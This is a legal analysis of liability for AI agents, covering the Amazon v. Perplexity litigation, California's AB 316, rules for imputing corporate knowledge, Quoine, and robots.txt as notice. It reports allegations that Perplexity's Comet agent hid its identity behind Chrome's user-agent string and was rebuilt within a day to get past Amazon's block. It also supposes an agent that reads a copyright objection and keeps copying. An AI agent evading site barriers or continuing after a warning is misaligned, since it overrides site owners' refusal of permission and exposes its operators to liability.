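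The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires covered platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including realistic fakes made with AI, within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A covered platform is, broadly, a public website or app that mainly offers a forum for users' own content. A valid request must identify the image, state that the person believes in good faith that its publication was not consensual, and include a signature and contact details. Most agents' developers aren't covered platforms merely because they offer an agent, but a social network that lets agents post, or uses one to sort removal requests, may well be.

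The duty took effect on May 19, 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The 48 hours begin when the platform receives the request, whether or not an employee reads it. If an agent sorting the requests loses one, the platform has still missed the deadline. Knowledge matters again when the Commission seeks a civil penalty, which in 2025 could reach $53,088 per violation. Because the Act treats a missed removal as a breach of a Commission rule, the Commission must show that the company actually knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances fairly implied such knowledge. A platform that set up the required request channel and then left a valid request unanswered would have trouble denying that it knew.

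## Who is legally acting: the user, the deployer or the developer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. "Intentionally" describes the state of mind of whoever accesses the computer. If a court finds that a shopper accessed an online store and that the company that made the shopper's browser did not, warnings sent to the company don't show that it violated this provision. The company might still be liable for helping the shopper, though *Cox* has made such claims harder in copyright law. So when an agent continues after a warning, a court has to decide whose act it is before considering what that party knew.

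AI agents make it hard to identify who is legally acting because they divide work that one person used to do. A user names a goal, such as buying batteries. A model on the developer's servers picks each click, and a deployer may have set up the arrangement and paid for it. The user, developer and deployer can each argue, with some justification, that one of the others acted.

### *Power Ventures* and the letter that withdrew permission

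Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. As Judge Milan Smith recounts in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Power rewarded users who invited others to join, and caused messages to be sent to their friends within Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and put up technical blocks, but Power continued. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held Power liable under the computer fraud statute for continuing after the letter.

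Until the letter arrived, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough. The court compared the change to a bank banning someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the building. That person can't go back in just because they have the friend's key, since they also need the bank's permission.

Facebook's letter therefore had a stronger effect than a letter has in most copyright cases, where the copying infringes with or without one. It made Power's later access unauthorized and proved that Power knew it was. But the court assumed, without discussion, that Power was the party accessing Facebook's computers. Ten years later, in a case about an AI agent, the same court examined who was accessing the computers, and the plaintiff lost on that question.

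### Amazon's warnings and the missing identifier

Comet is a web browser from Perplexity, the AI search company. It runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba to Perplexity's chief executive, gives Amazon's version of events. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* adds dates and details from the complaint that followed.

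| Date | What Amazon says it did | How Amazon says Perplexity responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Objected to "Buy with Pro", which placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed | Agreed to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies reached terms |
| August 4, 2025 | Told Perplexity's chief business officer that agents must identify themselves | Denied that Comet was "agentic" |
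| August 19, 2025 | Put up a technical barrier against the agent | Released a new version within 24 hours that got past it |
| September 12 and 29, 2025 | Told the chief executive that the access was unauthorized | Gave no legitimate justification, and on October 2 made Comet free for everyone |
| October 31, 2025 | Sent the formal letter, with a deadline of November 3 | Published a blog post accusing Amazon of bullying |

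Most of the above is one side's allegation. In its shorter account, the Ninth Circuit says Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that the company's AI products could not enter the store, and told Perplexity again after the launch.

The dispute centered on the "user-agent string", a short piece of text that a browser sends with each request to identify itself to the website. According to the complaint, Comet sent the same string as Chrome even when the agent was doing the shopping, so its visits looked like those of a human customer. A distinct string would have let Amazon see when a user had switched on the agent and block it. Without one, Amazon's engineers had to pick the agent out from ordinary traffic by analyzing network and browser data.

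If the case depends on Perplexity's state of mind, the missing identifier will be important evidence. A company that keeps disguising its agent after a website has asked for a label can hardly claim that it didn't know of the objection. The 24-hour workaround would be stronger evidence, but the parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's string after Amazon blocked it. Perplexity also has an innocent explanation for its general approach. It regards the Assistant as working for a customer who has already logged in, and the company says in Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that the customer's password stays on their device and never reaches Perplexity's servers. In Perplexity's view, Amazon was asking it to help turn away Amazon's own customers.

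### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, under the federal statute and its California counterpart. It argued that a trespass involving "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the other side while the case is pending. To get one, a plaintiff must show, among other things, that it will probably win.

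Judge Maxine Chesney called the matter close at the hearing but later ruled for Amazon, in an order that Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026) dates to March 9. She found strong evidence that Perplexity, through Comet, entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. A plaintiff also needs losses of at least $5,000 in a year, and Amazon easily exceeded that in staff time alone.

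The warnings mattered a great deal under this reasoning because they showed that Amazon had refused permission. Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then kept it on hold.

### Why the Ninth Circuit reversed

On August 4, 2026, a three-judge panel set the injunction aside. Smith's opinion starts from the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court described in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as a folder or database. Smith reads the word "whoever" to mean that a person must do the entering. That includes companies, which count as persons under federal law, but not the Assistant, because it is a tool, however advanced it may be.

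Whether Perplexity used the tool to enter Amazon's computers then depended on the route the data takes. When a customer opens a product page in Comet, the browser on the customer's computer requests the page from Amazon, and Amazon sends it there. The Assistant then reads what is on the screen and consults Perplexity, whose servers never communicate with Amazon's. Smith held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions do not, by themselves, amount to entry, and that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

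The panel was also cautious because the computer fraud statute is mainly a criminal law. Courts give its words the same meaning in civil suits, so they resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favor there too, under the rule of lenity. Smith thought Amazon's reading might even expose ordinary customers to prosecution for conspiring in or aiding Perplexity's unauthorized access, and doubted that Congress had wanted that.

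The California claim failed for the same reason, but the opinion is less convincing here. California's statute also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. A server that sends the instruction to press "buy" seems to cause input to Amazon's computers in the ordinary sense of the word. Smith accepted that the state definition might be broader but said the statute still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy 2026), Kieran McCarthy welcomes the ruling but also considers the California law the broader of the two.

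Amazon's warnings played no part in the panel's reasoning. They bear on authorization, and the panel expressly declined to reach that element because Amazon was likely to fail on the preceding one, access. *Power Ventures* assumed access and analyzed authorization, so the two decisions are compatible. A cease-and-desist letter still withdraws permission from whoever is accessing the computer, but Amazon sent its letter to a company that, on this record, probably wasn't accessing it, and the customers who were had received no letter.

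### The best case for each side

Amazon's strongest argument is that the Assistant's acts are Perplexity's because the software acts autonomously and Perplexity's servers direct it. A customer may type one sentence, and the agent then follows instructions from those servers for everything else, from the search terms to the order in which it opens pages. Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as proceeding autonomously and behaving "like an efficient human shopper". *Power Ventures* also supported Amazon's argument, since the messages in that case were not the users' alone even though Power's users, too, had agreed to them.

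Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at the checkout. Nobody thinks Apple enters Amazon's computers when that happens. Perplexity argued that any intent should belong to the user, because the Assistant is "mere computer software" with no intent beyond what the user directs. Nine months earlier, a company blog post quoted in TipRanks' *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon* had contrasted the software of the past, a tool like a wrench, with software that is becoming "an assistant, an employee, an agent". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since the employee in the blog post works for the customer. They still conflict somewhat, because an employee, unlike a wrench, can do things the employer didn't intend.

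Perplexity also relied on *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial judge's decision about a browser extension called UpVoice. The extension logged what people received from Facebook during normal use of the site and sent it to BrandTotal. The judge held that this wasn't access to Facebook's computers, because the data had already reached the users. Amazon replied that the Assistant navigates, while UpVoice only collected data passively. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the Assistant seems to do more than that, and so found that neither side's preferred precedent fit the case exactly.

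Amazon seems to have the better argument about who chooses the steps, but Perplexity clearly has the better one about whose computer contacts the store, and the court treated that second question as decisive. Its approach works well enough when the agent does what the customer asked, because a person who asks for batteries does intend to enter the store. It works less well when an agent reads a notice forbidding it to continue and continues anyway, since the customer may know nothing of the notice and, on the court's reasoning, the developer isn't the one acting.

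Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments follow McCarthy's post, considers this an old problem and compares the ruling with two earlier cases. In one, the cable company Cablevision offered a video recorder as a service and kept the recordings on its own equipment. An appeals court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. The court contrasted a customer who gives a command to an automatic system with one who asks a human employee to operate the copying machine. An AI agent doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it takes requests in ordinary language and decides what to copy, much as an employee would, but no person at the developer makes the decision.

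The other case is *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). The facts are murky, but as Goldman reads them, RMG gave ticket brokers software that grabbed scarce concert tickets, and the brokers ran it. RMG also kept helping the brokers, for instance by relaying purchase requests through many of its own internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman asks whether, under the reasoning in Amazon's case, Ticketmaster should have sued the brokers instead, or whether *RMG* suggests that Amazon should win against Perplexity on some other theory.

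One way to reconcile the cases is that RMG's addresses contacted the ticket seller, while Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon. Courts could also look closely at what each provider did to help its customers, which Goldman thinks the new opinion invites them to do. The line between lawful and unlawful help would then be undefined and hard to predict, and defendants would spend heavily to find it. The warnings would also become relevant again. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity rebuilt Comet overnight to get past a barrier, Perplexity starts to look like RMG, a company that keeps working to get its customers access.

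### What the ruling left open

On August 18, Amazon petitioned the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its August opinion. It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which AI agents may enter secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon also called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused the petition on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the opinion stands.

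The panel's August ruling addressed only a preliminary injunction, and the lawsuit continues. Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The trial court doesn't appear to have ruled on the new complaint yet. The accusation could matter a good deal, because the August ruling rested on what Perplexity's servers did and didn't do. Smith expressly left open whether, on a different record, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that means Perplexity itself gains entry.

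The law firm Ropes & Gray concludes that the product's architecture decided the case, and that an agent that contacts other companies' servers directly may fare worse. Meta's personal agent Muse, which launched within weeks, in September 2026, may be an example. Deutscher explains in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* (2026) that each copy runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of Meta's infrastructure. A second Meta agent reviews purchases and other sensitive actions. If the virtual machines contact Amazon themselves, it is harder for Meta than for Perplexity to argue that only the user accesses the store. Meta has also been warned, since Constantin reports that it declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

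This means two developers could run the same model, give it the same instructions and ignore the same warning letter, yet perhaps only the one whose machines fetch the page would count as accessing the site. That difference will seem arbitrary to someone who cares about who decided to continue. The best defense of it is that the statute is about breaking into computers, and that a criminal law should depend on something a defendant can check beforehand.

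The opinion also doesn't address whether Perplexity can avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns AI companies that contract and intellectual property claims also remain available. Contract claims can matter even when a court finds no unauthorized access. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, which collected public profiles, was not accessing LinkedIn's site without authorization. But Ropes & Gray notes that a trial judge later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

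The last open question, which Goldman raises, is what follows for Perplexity's customers now that a court has named them as the ones accessing Amazon. Smith added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon may have begun to answer Goldman's question on September 20, when it started blocking Muse. People who had sent the agent shopping saw a popup stating that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon had sent its earlier warnings to a developer, but this one goes to users at the time of access, and the Ninth Circuit regards them as the ones acting. A customer who continued after seeing it would find it hard to deny having notice.

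A claim against such a customer would most naturally be for breach of contract. *Power Ventures* held that breaking a website's terms of use is not by itself a computer fraud violation, and suing its own shoppers would hurt a website's business. A deployer is a more attractive target. If a company runs Comet on its office computers to buy supplies, the company is in effect the user, and a letter to its purchasing department could withdraw its permission just as Facebook's letter withdrew Power's. The position is less clear for a travel site that offers a rented agent to its own customers. The customer names the destination, the travel site writes the system prompt, and the developer's model chooses what to click. Under the August opinion, a court would ask whose machine contacts the airline, which might be the customer's, the travel site's or the developer's.

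### California's bar on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not assert, as a defense, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, effective January 1, 2026. A defendant therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody acted because the AI did it alone.

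The statute removes only one defense. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. For negligence, that means proving that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss. If the claim requires intent or knowledge, the plaintiff must prove that too, and punitive damages in California still require malice, oppression or fraud. Defendants keep their other defenses and may offer evidence that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly or wholly at fault.

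AB 316 therefore doesn't settle whose act it was. "Developed, modified, or used" covers the developer, the deployer and the user, and each of them may still blame the other two. The law probably wouldn't bar Perplexity's argument, because Perplexity argued that the software does what the user directs, not that the Assistant acted on its own. AB 316 is also a state law, so it can't change the elements of a federal claim such as copyright infringement or a violation of the computer fraud statute.

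It is less certain how AB 316's bar affects a defendant who denies willfulness. Suppose a deployer's lawyer argues that the agent kept acting for ten days without any employee knowing. The plaintiff may object that this is the barred defense reworded. But the statute is aimed at arguments about what caused the harm, and this argument concerns what the deployer knew. A court should probably allow it, since otherwise the plaintiff would not have to prove the deployer's mental state.

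### The photographs again

In the photograph example, how many of the 800 copies came after a warning to the party that made them depends on who is legally acting. If the agent works through a browser on the deployer's own computer and saves the pictures there, the deployer makes the copies, by analogy with the Perplexity and Cablevision cases. The day 3 email went to the deployer, which made 680 copies afterwards, or 240 if a court counts only from the alert that an employee dismissed on day 14. The day 10 letter went to the developer, which on this view copied nothing, so the letter would matter only to a claim of secondary liability.

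If the developer's servers visit the website, choose the photographs and store them, the owner has a fair argument that the developer is copying. The day 10 letter then becomes the most important document in the case, because 400 copies came after it. The developer would cite *Cablevision* and argue that the deployer, its customer, made the copies by requesting them. The owner would reply that Cablevision's customers chose which program to record, while this deployer asked for pictures of lighthouses and the model chose the specific photographs.

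It is unclear how the notice that the agent read on day 1 fits into either version. If the agent is a tool, showing it a warning does not by itself warn a person, just as a sign does not warn a drone's owner when the drone photographs it. Whether the deployer should have checked what its tool recorded is a separate question about knowledge, and it arises only after the court has decided that the deployer was acting.

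The analysis would be different for an unauthorized access claim. Suppose the pictures are behind a subscriber login, the deployer has an account, and the day 3 email also cancels its permission to enter. If the deployer is the one entering, *Power Ventures* suggests that every visit from day 4 on is unauthorized, even though the same visits were lawful on day 2. The owner would still need $5,000 of losses within a year. Amazon could reach that in a few days of its engineers' time, but a photographer working alone might not. If the deployer's staff never opened the email, the deployer could argue that it didn't know its permission had been canceled, whereas Power knew that Facebook had told it to stop.

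AB 316 would help the website's owner if the agent's visits had also slowed the site until it stopped taking orders. The owner could sue in California for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with movable property that courts there have extended to computers. The deployer couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had decided by itself to request the same pages thousands of times. The deployer could still argue that the site failed for some other reason, or that a fault in the developer's software was to blame.

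## Whose knowledge counts: staff, contractors and the agent itself

After a court finds that a company made the copies, it must still decide what the company knew. A company learns only through the people and systems that work for it. If a manager opens the photographer's letter, the company's knowledge is hard to dispute. The question is harder when two employees each know only some of the facts, when a contractor reads the warning, or when only the software reads it.

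### How an employee's knowledge becomes the company's

American courts take the basic rules from agency law, in which an "agent" is a person, such as an employee, lawyer or contractor, who agrees to act for a "principal" and under the principal's control. To avoid confusion with AI agents, this section calls that person a representative. The usual reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a statement of the case law that judges often follow although it is not itself law.

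Under Section 5.02, a notification given to a representative counts as notice to the company if the representative had authority to receive it, or reasonably appeared to. If a receptionist signs for the photographer's letter and then loses it, the company has still received notice.

Under Section 5.03 of the Restatement, a company has notice of any fact that its representative knows, or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the representative's duties. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, reports that a federal appeals court relied on this rule in a dispute over roofing shingles made by Tamko, which had printed its terms of purchase on the wrapping. The homeowners never saw the wrapping, but the roofers they had hired did, and the court held the homeowners to the terms. By the same reasoning, a deployer that pays an outside contractor to run its AI agent will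 usually have notice of complaints the contractor receives about that work.

The rule has limits. If one of the deployer's delivery drivers hears about the photographer's complaint at a party, the deployer doesn't have notice of it, because complaints about copying have nothing to do with the driver's job. Knowledge also passes only from representative to principal, and the principal gets no more than the representative had. If the employee who dismissed the alert on day 14 never read it, that employee had reason to know of the objection but didn't actually know of it, so the deployer has notice without actual knowledge.

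Section 5.04 makes an exception for representatives who act against the company and solely for their own or another person's purposes. The company isn't charged with what they know. Loewenstein (2013), in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, describes the exception as covering conduct "entirely adverse" to the principal. The Ninth Circuit's *Adverse Interest Exception*, a model jury instruction updated in August 2026, calls the exception narrow. It lists situations in which the company may still be liable, including when the company knowingly received a benefit from what the representative did, or when the outsider dealt with the representative in good faith.

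An employee who hides the photographer's email so that the project meets its deadline is therefore not disloyal in the required sense, since the deployer wants the project finished. The exception would fit an employee whom a competitor secretly paid to get the deployer sued. A deployer's argument that the AI agent "went rogue" and so acted against the company also fails if the agent was still collecting the pictures it had been told to collect.

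### Adding up what several employees know

The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the leading case for combining employees' knowledge. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, cashed two to four checks with one teller, each for less than $10,000, and received a single bundle of cash totaling more than $10,000. The bank filed no reports. Prosecutors had to prove the failure was willful, which under this statute meant that the bank knew of the reporting duty and specifically intended to violate it.

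The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second employee another part and a third the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies routinely divide up information and shouldn't be able to plead ignorance because no single employee knew all of it.

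The opposing view appears in the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010). The company, known as SAIC, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material and had promised to avoid conflicts of interest, but it also had business with firms that stood to gain from recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes knowingly false requests for government money. The trial judge told the jury to combine everything SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jury found SAIC liable, and the tripled damages plus penalties came to about $6.5 million.

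The appeals court set aside that part of the judgment. The instruction allowed the jury to find that SAIC acted knowingly even if nobody there knew about both the contract and the conflicting business, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court thought this would punish a firm for a failure of communication, which is at most negligence. In earlier cases, it had doubted that a company's intent can be established by combining the states of mind of several people.

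The D.C. Circuit said that *Bank of New England* was different because the proof of bad intent there depended on particular employees. A former teller did testify that one head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because he was "a good customer". But the distinction is less clear than the D.C. Circuit suggested, because the jury in *Bank of New England* could also find willfulness from "flagrant organizational indifference" without identifying a guilty employee, and the First Circuit approved that too.

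The wording of the statutes better explains the different results. The False Claims Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning the truth, the government can try to prove recklessness directly and doesn't need to add up innocent pieces of knowledge. Willfulness in civil copyright law also includes recklessness and willful blindness, so the D.C. Circuit's reasoning fits the photograph example better.

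The receptionist might read the day 3 email and file it without knowing which websites the agent visits, while an engineer has the list of websites but never sees the email. If a court combines their knowledge, the deployer knew from day 3 that it was copying this photographer's pictures against her wishes. If the court follows the D.C. Circuit, the photographer must show that one person had both facts, or that the deployer was reckless to run an agent with no way of getting complaints to the engineer. For an offense that requires intent, combining the facts still wouldn't show that anyone meant to do wrong.

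### When only the software has read the warning

The objection on the web page is harder to attribute to the deployer, since nobody at the company has even half of the information on day 1. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) rules out the simplest answer, which would be to treat the AI agent as the company's representative and impute what it read to the company. Under the Restatement, agency arises when one person asks another person to act for them and that other person consents. Its commentary classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook writer, also concludes that a program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function".

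When a human representative appoints another person to help, the Restatement treats the helper as a representative of the original principal too, so the helper's knowledge can count as the principal's. An AI agent that starts subagents has not appointed a person, so this rule does not attribute what the subagents read to the principal either.

In *Putting GenAI on Notice*, Atkinson (2025) discusses the bots that copy websites to train AI models, and accepts that bots are not agents but draws the opposite conclusion about notice. Atkinson argues that if a bot is a tool, everything it does is the deployer's own act, just as a construction worker is responsible for whatever the hammer hits. A bot that copies a site's terms page has therefore given the deployer actual notice of the terms. It doesn't matter that the bot didn't understand them, because people are bound by online terms they haven't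 understood or even read. A deployer that programs its bot to skip the terms page must have known that the terms existed.

The argument is strong in contract law, where courts care about what a party had a fair chance to read. Companies could otherwise escape every website's terms by sending software instead of staff. A federal judge in California accepted a similar argument in *Cairo v. CrossMedia* (2005). Cairo's software had collected store advertisements from CrossMedia's pages, which carried terms of use, and the judge held that this repeated, automated use was enough to impute knowledge of the terms to Cairo. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a federal appeals court compared a company whose robot queried a database every day to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand each morning and sees the price sign only on the way out. After a few mornings, that person can't claim to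 be unaware of the price. Verio, however, had admitted that it knew the terms.

The argument is weaker on willfulness, because a hammer's blow is the worker's act but nobody learns anything from what the hammer touches. *Cairo* decided only where the companies had to sue, and a judge might hesitate to use the same reasoning to multiply damages by five. Atkinson's argument about skipping the terms page is stronger on willfulness because it rests on what a person knew when programming the bot.

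The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has enacted, takes a different approach to commercial messages. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, explains that the Act and its federal counterpart let "electronic agents" form contracts without human review, and that the decision to deploy the software supplies the necessary intent. Under Section 15 of the Act, a company can receive an electronic record "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". The record must enter a system that the company has designated or uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, and the company must be able to retrieve it.

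If the deployer has connected its AI agent to the public inbox, the day 3 email fits this rule very well, and it makes no difference that only software opened it. The web page doesn't fit, because the agent fetched it and the photographer didn't send it to the deployer's system. The Act also covers only transactions between parties who have agreed to do business electronically, and a stranger's objection is not one. Even where the Act applies, it helps the photographer show notice but not knowledge.

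Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to do away with most of this difficulty by redefining corporate knowledge. On this proposal, a company knows what its systems can find quickly and reliably. Each way of finding a fact gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + search time ÷ reference time)

The company knows the fact if its best score reaches a threshold that depends on the legal standard and the stakes. With a reference time of one hour, a one-minute log search that is wrong 5% of the time scores about 0.93, while a 40-hour search through boxes of paper with the same error rate scores about 0.02. The deployer would therefore probably know on day 1 what its agent had read, if it could search the agent's log.

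The idea fits courts' existing sense that ignorance is less excusable when the answer could have been found in a minute. But nobody at the deployer has a reason to search for the photographer's objection until somebody complains, because it is one sentence among perhaps millions that the agent read. Most cases would also depend on the reference time and the threshold, and no court has set either.

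### *Quoine* and the programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to find human knowledge behind a computer's act. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software written by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. If the exchange had too few other orders to work out a sensible price, the software offered to sell ether for 10 bitcoin each. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine caused such a shortage, and the software sold ether to other customers at about 250 times the market rate. No human on either side knew until later. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

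Quoine argued that the contracts were void or could be set aside because the buyers had been mistaken about the price. It had to show that B2C2 knew of the mistake or, in one version of the argument, should have known. The majority held that when a deterministic program makes a contract, a court should look at the programmer's state of mind. Such a program always produces the same output from the same input, so it can do only what the programmer set it up to do. The court therefore asked whether Boonen had written the software knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept the price, and intending to profit from the mistake. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 from unexpected events, and B2C2 won.

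The majority added that a court should consider knowledge gained at any time up to the making of the contract, which matters more for warnings than the programmer test itself. If the programmer, or "the person running the algorithm", learns of the mistake and lets the program continue in order to take advantage of it, that later knowledge counts.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, thought it strange to ask what a programmer had foreseen months earlier and ignore what happened. He would have asked what Boonen, or any reasonable trader, would have thought if they had seen the trades as they were made. The answer was easy, because B2C2 had looked at the trades the next morning and written to Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and would have let Quoine undo the trades.

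An AI agent built on a language model isn't deterministic in the court's sense, because it can respond differently to the same page on different days. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for computers that might be said to have minds of their own. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the same Singapore doctrine, discusses whose mental state should count when such a system makes the contract.

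The programmer test works poorly for AI agents. In the photograph example, the developer's engineers had never heard of the photographer when they trained the model, and an employee of the deployer wrote the system prompt before day 1. None of them knew of any objection, so the test would clear both companies unless the prompt contained something incriminating, such as an order to ignore copyright notices. The majority's rule about later knowledge is more useful. If an employee understands the alert on day 14 and leaves the agent running because the pictures are valuable, the deployer is in the same position as the trader who discovers the mistake and lets the program continue.

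Mance's approach would treat the deployer as knowing of the objection from day 1, because anyone there who had seen it on the page would have understood it at once. But he proposed his test to decide whether B2C2 could keep a windfall, and it makes sense for that purpose. Using it to punish would be a much bigger step, because a court would have to pretend that somebody had read the warning, and failing to read a warning would then never be an excuse.

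### robots.txt as a notice

A website's robots.txt file is an unusual warning because it is meant only for software to read. In December 2025, the court in the OpenAI litigation ruled that ignoring the file does not count as getting around an access control, but it did not decide what the file proves about knowledge.

A robots.txt file is often imprecise evidence of an objection, because it works by naming bots and a site can't name a bot it has never heard of. Atkinson cites figures from 2024 showing that nearly six times as many sites blocked OpenAI's GPTBot as blocked Meta's FacebookBot, a gap that is hard to explain by weaker objections to Meta. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence of consent. American judges have disagreed about whether failing to opt out implies permission. In *Parker v. Yahoo* (2008), a judge inferred permission from an author's failure to opt out, though not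 necessarily for copying after the author sued. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), another judge refused to infer permission from the absence of a robots.txt block.

An entry that does name the deployer's bot is much better evidence. Atkinson argues that it should at least lead the deployer to check the site's terms, and that a company that ignores the file takes the risk of breaching them. The evidence would be stronger still if the company's software normally obeyed such files, because somebody must then have made an exception for this site, and that person's knowledge can be imputed to the company in the ordinary way. If the software never looks for the file, the site's owner can show a policy of not checking, which supports an argument of recklessness.

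Under EU law, a valid machine-readable notice can remove a company's permission to copy a work even if no person saw the notice. The 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved the right in an appropriate way, such as "machine-readable means" for material online. The dispute is then about whether the reservation took an appropriate form. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled against a photographer whose picture had gone into a dataset for AI training. The picture agency's website had used ordinary prose to ban automated copying, and the court was not persuaded that software could have acted on that in 2021. Today's AI agents read prose easily, so the same words might well count as machine-readable now.

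### How specific a warning must be

*Viacom v. YouTube* (2012) is the main authority on how much detail a warning needs. Viacom sued YouTube for copyright infringement over tens of thousands of clips that users had uploaded, and YouTube relied on the DMCA's protection for hosts. There was evidence that YouTube's staff knew infringing clips were common, but the appeals court held that this was not enough, since a host can remove only material it can identify. The host must actually know of specific infringing items, or know facts that would make specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person.

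The court nevertheless sent the case back, because some internal messages seemed to refer to particular clips. In one, a founder listed well-known shows that were still on the site. The court also held that willful blindness to specific infringement can count as knowledge. YouTube won again in the trial court in 2013, and the companies settled the next year.

The Ninth Circuit applied a similar idea outside the DMCA in *Luvdarts v. AT&T Mobility* (2013). Owners of multimedia messages had sent phone companies a 150-page list of titles. The list didn't identify who had infringed which title, or when, so it didn't give the companies knowledge they could act on.

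How much detail a warning needs depends on how much the recipient has to search. A developer with millions of tasks running needs an account, a website and a time, or at least enough information to find them. The deployer in the photograph example runs one agent on one job, so "Stop copying the photographs on my website" gives it all the information it needs, even without a list of 800 titles. *Viacom* also interpreted a protection for hosts, and a company that does the copying itself has no comparable right to an itemized complaint.

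A warning can also help the owner prove what a user knew. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system starts several subordinate bots, which copy large amounts of protected material. Mukherjee and Chang point out that such a general request is not evidence that the user knew of any specific infringement or was willfully blind to it. They are right about the first report. But if the owner then writes to the user, identifies the website and explains what the bots did there, a user who makes the same request the next day will find it much harder to deny knowledge or willful blindness.

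### Between the developer and the deployer

A letter to the developer does not automatically count as notice to the deployer, or vice versa. They are separate companies, and buying a service does not make the seller the buyer's representative. To be a representative under the Restatement's definition, the developer would have to agree to act on the deployer's behalf and subject to its control. A developer that sells the same agent to thousands of customers on standard terms has normally not agreed to this.

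A warning sent to the developer or a consulting firm may count as notice to the deployer if the recipient runs the agent for that deployer alone, takes daily instructions from it and handles complaints about the work. The recipient then resembles the roofers in the Tamko case. Section 5.03 makes an exception for facts that a representative has a duty to someone else to keep secret, which could cover a complaint that the developer received in confidence from another customer.

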